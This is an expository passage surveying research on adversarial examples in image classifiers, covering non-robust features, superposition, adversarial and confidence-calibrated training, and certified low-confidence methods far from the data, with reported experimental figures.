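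In another version, a network trained on MNIST digits labelled pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91% of real MNIST digits correctly.

Wallace regards all these experiments, including the original one, as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that this is close to their own view. The new network copies the first network's features, and copying them wouldn't help it classify clean images unless they were useful there.

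The clothes experiment is also some of the best evidence that predictions far from the data can carry information. Clothes look nothing like digits, but a digit classifier's labels for them were enough to train another network to recognize digits. The labels must therefore be related to the patterns that distinguish digits. But the new network learned from thousands of labels together, and the label "8" doesn't describe anything a person would see in a dress.

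Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation using two classes, cats and guacamole. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and each guacamole image up by 2ε, and the researchers swap the labels. When a new network is trained on these shifted images, its boundary first follows them closely, then bends until it is ε above the shifted cats and ε below the shifted guacamole images. This is where the first network's boundary was, so the new network also classifies clean images correctly.

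If this is right, "up" and "down" needn't correspond to anything that distinguishes real cats from real guacamole. But the explanation works only if the boundary bends in this way. A flat boundary halfway between the two groups of shifted images would separate them just as well, and every clean image would then lie on it. Shamir and colleagues say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on non-robust features.

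### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples designed to fool only one network. The attack on a network f also uses ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, trained from different starting weights. It minimises

loss(f, x, target class) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x, correct class)

The second term penalises any perturbation that would also fool the other networks. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with these examples and with ordinary PGD examples, using a budget of 8/255.

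| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network predicts the target | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network also predicts the target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the perturbed images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Clean images that receive the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Predictions on the adversarial examples from two studies are meaningless in all three senses. Nakkiran's examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean images. It learned to match the visible class to the shifted label, and gave 75.9% of clean images that label. Crawford and colleagues got similar results, with accuracy on clean images of 7.8% for fixed targets and 11.3% for random ones.

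In Nakkiran's experiment, the visible rule influenced the new network more than the perturbations did, even with ordinary PGD. When the attack instead limited the perturbations' Euclidean length to 2.5, the perturbations had slightly more influence (33.2% compared with 27.3%). How much a new network learns from the perturbations therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also made a dataset without any non-robust features. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after its first epoch, so its vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

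Nakkiran objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on the data. For example, the earlier score x − 10y is a non-robust counterpart of x when all the data lie on the horizontal axis. Engstrom and colleagues cite the fixed-target experiment in reply to a similar objection. An attack on x − 10y would change only y, so a new network would learn to link x with the wrong class and fail on clean images. The networks in the experiment did much better, so the perturbations must have changed more than a useless term like y.

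### How common each kind of adversarial example is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce examples that affect only one network. They trained four more networks from different starting weights and averaged their predictions. They then measured how much this average changed between an original image and its adversarial version. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between clean images of the two classes.

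For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore often exploit weaknesses of a single network, while those at the usual budget of 8/255 nearly always also affect the other networks.

The score measures only whether networks agree, and the link to useful features is an inference from experiments like Nakkiran's. Crawford and colleagues supported this inference with a separate test, in which they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images as they had during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct class.

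The main claim of Ilyas and colleagues holds in a limited form. Engstrom and colleagues say they meant to allow that adversarial examples can be bugs, but that fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because networks would still rely on useful features that attackers can reverse. The fixed-target results support this, as does the fact that most ordinary perturbations at the usual budget affect several networks. But all these perturbations are short, so they don't show whether predictions stay meaningful much farther along the same rays. At those distances, earlier experiments found directions that consistently affected a class but had no visible connection to it.

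### Perturbations that people can recognise

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could change such a part without changing which animal a person sees.

The connection between predictions off the manifold and meaning is easier to see in robust networks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that their representations match human perception better than those of standard networks. Adversarial examples for robust networks also begin to resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to deeper dimples in the decision boundary, which give the gradient a larger component along the manifold.

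Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar effect for two normally distributed classes. With independent features, adversarial training makes the classifier treat a feature whose true variance is s as if its variance were

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. In the earlier example, with 1/λ = 0.5, the visible feature's variance rises from 1 to 1.87 and the faint feature's from 0.001 to 0.52. The faint feature's weight therefore falls from 100 times that of the visible one to about a third of it. For the standard classifier, the most damaging direction is 84 degrees away from the line between the class averages. For the robust classifier it is only 14 degrees away, so the perturbation looks much more like a change from one class to the other.

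Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute the resemblance to how robust networks behave off the manifold. If a network's output changes much less when the input leaves the manifold than when the input moves along it, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold. A step along the gradient then turns one plausible image into another, and a person can see what has changed.

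They confirmed this pattern in networks made robust by adversarial training, a gradient penalty or smoothing over random noise. Greater off-manifold robustness generally went with gradients that looked more meaningful, but they also describe excessive robustness, which affects both accuracy and how meaningful the gradients are. They measured how meaningful the gradients were by comparing them with those of generative models, so the result depends on how well these models capture what people see.

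### Superposition

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with d dimensions can represent more than d features if it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network reads feature j as

aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The network's readout of a feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it. This interference is usually small on natural images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.1 brings the readout of feature j to 1, even though feature j isn't in the image. A person would see nothing of the predicted class, because the perturbation consists of many weak and mostly unrelated features.

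Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task in which they could calculate the correct class after every perturbation. A small linear network compressed evidence about k classes into a layer with fewer than k dimensions. The best perturbation for turning one class into another can be calculated from how the class directions overlap. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. Such close agreement is less surprising in a linear network, where the logits have the same gradients everywhere.

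Stevinson and colleagues found that the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more similar. Correlations in the training data influence this arrangement, so networks trained on similar data can end up with similar interference between features. The same wrong prediction can therefore appear in many networks even if the perturbation doesn't contain a pattern typical of the predicted class. Attacks on vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output also had the structure the researchers predicted. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

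In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the amount of superposition in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They suggest that the relabelling experiment works because adversarial perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful on clean images.

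The evidence from full-sized image classifiers is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition in a ResNet-18 or change it directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders did better on more robust networks, as you would expect if those networks had less superposition, but this doesn't show that superposition made the standard networks vulnerable.

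## Whether training can change predictions far from the data

Most of the confident wrong predictions described so far came from standard networks, whose training provides no target output for inputs away from the data. The ReLU theorem implies that in a piecewise-linear network, confidence becomes high again somewhere along almost every ray. But it doesn't give the distance at which this happens, so training might still keep confidence low at every distance that matters for images.

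### What adversarial training leaves free

Ordinary adversarial training minimises

average over training images of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where no entry of δ may be larger than ε in size. An attack such as PGD approximates the maximum. The network therefore learns to give the correct label, with high confidence, throughout a small box around each training image. Training never computes the loss outside these boxes, so it can't distinguish between two networks that behave alike inside them and differently beyond. The flatter boundaries that adversarial training tends to produce are a side effect, and nothing requires them to continue past the box.

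Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested networks on perturbations larger than those used in training. They attacked each test image with up to seven methods and many restarts, and kept the worst result. For each network, they rejected predictions with confidence below a threshold, set to keep at least 99% of the clean images it classified correctly. The error rate is, in practice, the share of images for which some permitted perturbation produces a wrong label with confidence above the threshold.

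An MNIST network trained only on adversarial images, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, had an error rate of 1.7% when tested with changes of up to 0.3 and 100% with changes of up to 0.4. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a change of 0.4 leaves a black background at 0.4 or darker and a white stroke at 0.6 or lighter, so a person could still read the digit. When the largest allowed change doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, the error rate rose from 48.3% to 87.1% on SVHN and from 59.9% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10.

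Even the "trained distance" applies only to the norm used in training. The same MNIST network misclassified 84.8% of images under attacks with a Euclidean length of at most 3, although its training had included perturbations as long as 8.4. A short Euclidean attack can take the image out of the box by changing a few pixels by much more than 0.3.

Adversarial training also did little to reduce confidence far from the data. Stutz and colleagues searched near random images for inputs that the network classified with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the search exceeded the confidence threshold for 72.5% of the random images with the adversarially trained network and 83.3% with a standard one. On MNIST, it did so for all of them with both networks. On blends of a real 2 and a real 7, the adversarially trained network stayed confident even where the blend looked like neither digit.

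A larger budget isn't a general solution, because a large enough box contains images of other classes. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with two possible inputs, 0 and ε, which belong to different classes. Adversarial training with budget ε requires both labels at both points, so the best classifier under that objective predicts the more common class at both and gets the rarer input wrong. If the rarer input makes up 30% of the data, the error rate is 30%.

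### Confidence that falls with distance

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training changes the target label instead of the budget. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and leave half of them unchanged.
2. For each of the others, search within the budget ε for the perturbation δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability.
3. Calculate a weight λ, which falls from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows.
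4. Make the target a mixture, with weight λ on the correct class and weight 1 − λ spread evenly over all K classes.
5. Update the network on both halves of the batch.

The weight is

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value and ρ sets how fast the weight falls. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10.

Suppose there are ten classes and ε = 0.03. For a perturbation of 0.003, λ is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so the target assigns a probability of 41.4% to the correct class and 6.5% to each of the others. For a perturbation of 0.015, λ is 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001, so the correct class gets 10.1% and each of the others gets 9.99%. The network should therefore give all classes nearly equal probabilities once the perturbation reaches about half of ε. After training, the network rejects any input on which its confidence is below the threshold.

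This removes the conflict in the two-input example, because the adversarial target at distance ε is uniform and no longer contradicts the label of the clean input at that point. The best classifier therefore makes no errors.

But training still stops at ε, so the method works on larger attacks only if the network continues to follow the rule beyond ε. Suppose that, in a two-class network, the gap between the logits falls to 0 inside the box and remains 0 until ε. Beyond ε, the gap could stay at 0 or grow by 2 for every further ε of distance. The training loss would be the same in both cases, but the confidence at 3ε would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

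Stutz and colleagues argue that a uniform prediction is easier to extend beyond the box than a confident one. Confidence falls steeply inside the box, so the prediction is nearly uniform at the edge, and nothing in training pushes it away from uniform outside. By the ReLU theorem, however, the predictions of a network of this kind will almost always stop being uniform far enough out.

The table compares their method with adversarial training that also used half clean and half attacked images. Both kinds of network could reject inputs.

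| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Errors, adversarial training | Errors, calibrated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (as in training) | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 100% | 11.9% |
| SVHN | 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 (as in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |

The rule clearly extended past the trained range on MNIST, though only by a third of the budget, and it extended partly on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 the method failed at the doubled budget, but it was already failing on two thirds of the images inside the trained range, so the main problem there seems to be that the network never fully learned the rule.

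It did better against other kinds of attack. With Euclidean perturbations of length 2 on CIFAR-10, its error rate was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training. No attack that started from a random image got above the threshold on any of the three datasets. The method also reduced accuracy less. Its clean error rate on CIFAR-10, before any rejection, was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for a standard network.

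These numbers may make the network look better than it is. On SVHN, the best single attack run succeeded on 23.6% of images, and at least one of the 84 runs succeeded on 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but since the success rate rose so much with more runs, it might rise further with still more. The measure also doesn't penalise the network for rejecting a perturbed image that a person could easily recognise.

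### Low confidence on noise

In the same paper as the ReLU theorem, Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods that use noise images rather than perturbed photographs. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each batch with noise images and penalises the network for any confidence on them above the uniform level. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) changes each pixel of the noise images by up to 0.3 to raise the network's confidence before applying the penalty.

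Both methods lowered confidence on ordinary noise to the minimum, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% on CIFAR-100. The table shows mean confidence after attacks. These attacks had raised the confidence of standard networks to practically 100% on both kinds of image.

| Training data | Attacked noise, CEDA | Attacked noise, ACET | Attacked test images, CEDA | Attacked test images, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
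| MNIST | 10.2% | 16.2% | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| SVHN | 94.6% | 10.1% | 99.5% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 11.2% | 100% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 86.3% |

Training on plain noise lowered confidence mostly on the noise itself, and a small adversarial perturbation of that noise was enough to restore high confidence on three of the four datasets. Training on adversarially perturbed noise lowered confidence much more widely. It also had some effect on adversarially perturbed photographs, which Hein and colleagues found partly unexpected because those photographs stay close to real images.

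That effect is too small to rely on. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a clean image had higher confidence than an attacked one was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Since mean confidence on clean images was 94.8%, many attacked images must still have had very high confidence, while others had very low confidence.

High confidence also returned farther from the data, as the theorem implies. In Hein and colleagues' test with brightened noise, ACET raised the median brightening factor needed to reach high confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, while the factor for CIFAR-100 stayed at 9.9. After the brightened images were clipped to the valid pixel range, confidence stayed above 95% on 3.4% of them for CIFAR-10 and 50.2% for SVHN.

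ACET has no guarantee for any part of a ray, and better attacks have since weakened its measured results. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ACET, using photographs in place of noise, then attacked CIFAR-100 images with changes of at most 0.01. The chance that a real CIFAR-10 image had higher confidence than one of these attacked images fell to 4.0%.

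### Guarantees of low confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee by changing the architecture. They added two density models, one for images like the training data and one for all other images. Let r be how many times more probable an input is under the first model than under the second, and let q be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives a class. If both kinds of image are equally common, the new probability of that class is

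(r·q + 1/K) / (r + 1)

Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier is certain, so q = 1. Its confidence becomes 99.1% if r = 100, 55% if r = 1 and 10.9% if r = 0.01.

Each density model is a mixture of normal distributions, and the distributions for unfamiliar images are at least twice as wide as those for familiar ones. The density of the narrower distributions falls faster with distance, so r goes to 0 in every direction. Meinke and Hein prove that, even for a ReLU network, confidence is nearly uniform across the classes once an input is far enough from every training image, and they give a formula for that distance.

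The guarantee therefore covers the far end of every adversarial ray, including rays that start at real images, but not the beginning. Suppose each density model is a single normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with the same centre and with standard deviations σ and 2σ. Then r only falls to 1 at 75σ from the centre, while a typical familiar image lies at 55σ. An attacker could move that image straight outwards by nearly 20σ, or sideways by about 51σ, before the limit on confidence dropped to 55%.

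Meinke and Hein measure distance so that a move in a low-variance direction counts up to 1,000 times as much as an equally long move in a high-variance direction. This should help against adversarial perturbations, which tend to lie along directions in which images hardly vary. But Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no guarantees close to the data, because mixtures of normal distributions are too simple to model photographs.

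Meinke and Hein also certified balls around 200 noise images per dataset, within which their network's confidence can't exceed 1.1 times the uniform level. Attacks inside the same balls always found inputs on which a standard network was more confident than on a typical test image. The balls are large, but none contained a training or test image, so the guarantee doesn't cover the starting points of attacks on photographs either.

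The formula lowers confidence without changing the order of the classes. The predicted class therefore changes exactly as often along a ray as it would without the density models. A network with guaranteed low confidence far from the data can still change its predicted class any number of times there.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead bounded confidence around unfamiliar images. Their method tracks the lowest and highest values each unit can take when every pixel varies within the budget. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on confidence, which training then lowers. The limits become loose in deep networks, so the classifier has to be shallow.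 Meinke and colleagues put its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at only 91%.

Their own method avoids this by leaving the guarantee to a second, smaller network that estimates the probability p that an input is familiar. The final confidence can't exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K)·p

so if p is at most 0.2 everywhere in a box around an unfamiliar image, ten-class confidence there is at most 28%. The classifier itself can be as deep as one likes, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for a standard network.

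The guarantee is modest. For house numbers attacked with changes of up to 0.01, the chance that a CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than the attacked image is at least 53.3%. The same attacks reduced that chance to 0.3% for the standard network.

The second network also forces confidence down at long distances. Its last hidden layer produces only values of zero or more, and all its output weights are negative. Far along a ray, each hidden value changes linearly with distance, and because it can't become negative, it must stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, the output falls without limit, p goes to 0 and confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues prove this for rays from the origin, but the argument also applies to rays that start at a photograph. The argument doesn't establish how far along the ray confidence begins to fall.

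Meinke and colleagues deliberately guarantee nothing near real images, because robustness there usually reduces accuracy. They suggest combining their method with a robust classifier if both kinds of robustness are needed. A different architecture can therefore avoid high confidence far from the data, but none of these guarantees covers the short distance over which an ordinary attack crosses the decision boundary.

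### Calibration, rejection and attacks of unseen size

Rejecting uncertain inputs makes an attack harder because the attacker has to change the label without lowering confidence. But the attacker can also try to get correctly classified inputs rejected. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) introduces perturbations that lower confidence while leaving the label correct. In one example, a ResNet-50 still labelled a photograph of a Samoyed correctly, but with a confidence of 2.3%. A system that rejects uncertain inputs would probably reject that photograph.

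*CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that a model under attack can keep the correct label while its confidence becomes far too high or too low. Robust accuracy therefore doesn't imply robust calibration, where calibration means how well confidence matches the actual chance of being right. The paper proposes limits on how far confidence can drift in an already trained model. These limits hold only for perturbations up to a chosen Euclidean length, so, like adversarial training, they don't constrain predictions farther along the ray.

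Another approach is to stop relying on confidence alone. *Learning to Verify* (2026) favours systems that compare several aspects of a model's behaviour before accepting a prediction, partly because a detector must also recognise attacks that weren't in its training data. It judges such systems by both the quality of their predictions and the share of inputs for which they give one, which would reveal if a network stays accurate by rejecting nearly everything.

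Robustness to attacks of sizes not seen in training remains an open problem. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), most defences work much less well against threats other than the one chosen in advance. New training losses have only marginally improved robustness across attack sizes. Larger networks help, but the benefit levels off as they get wider. The usual solution is to train a separate model for each attack size, which becomes unworkable when an attack could be any size.
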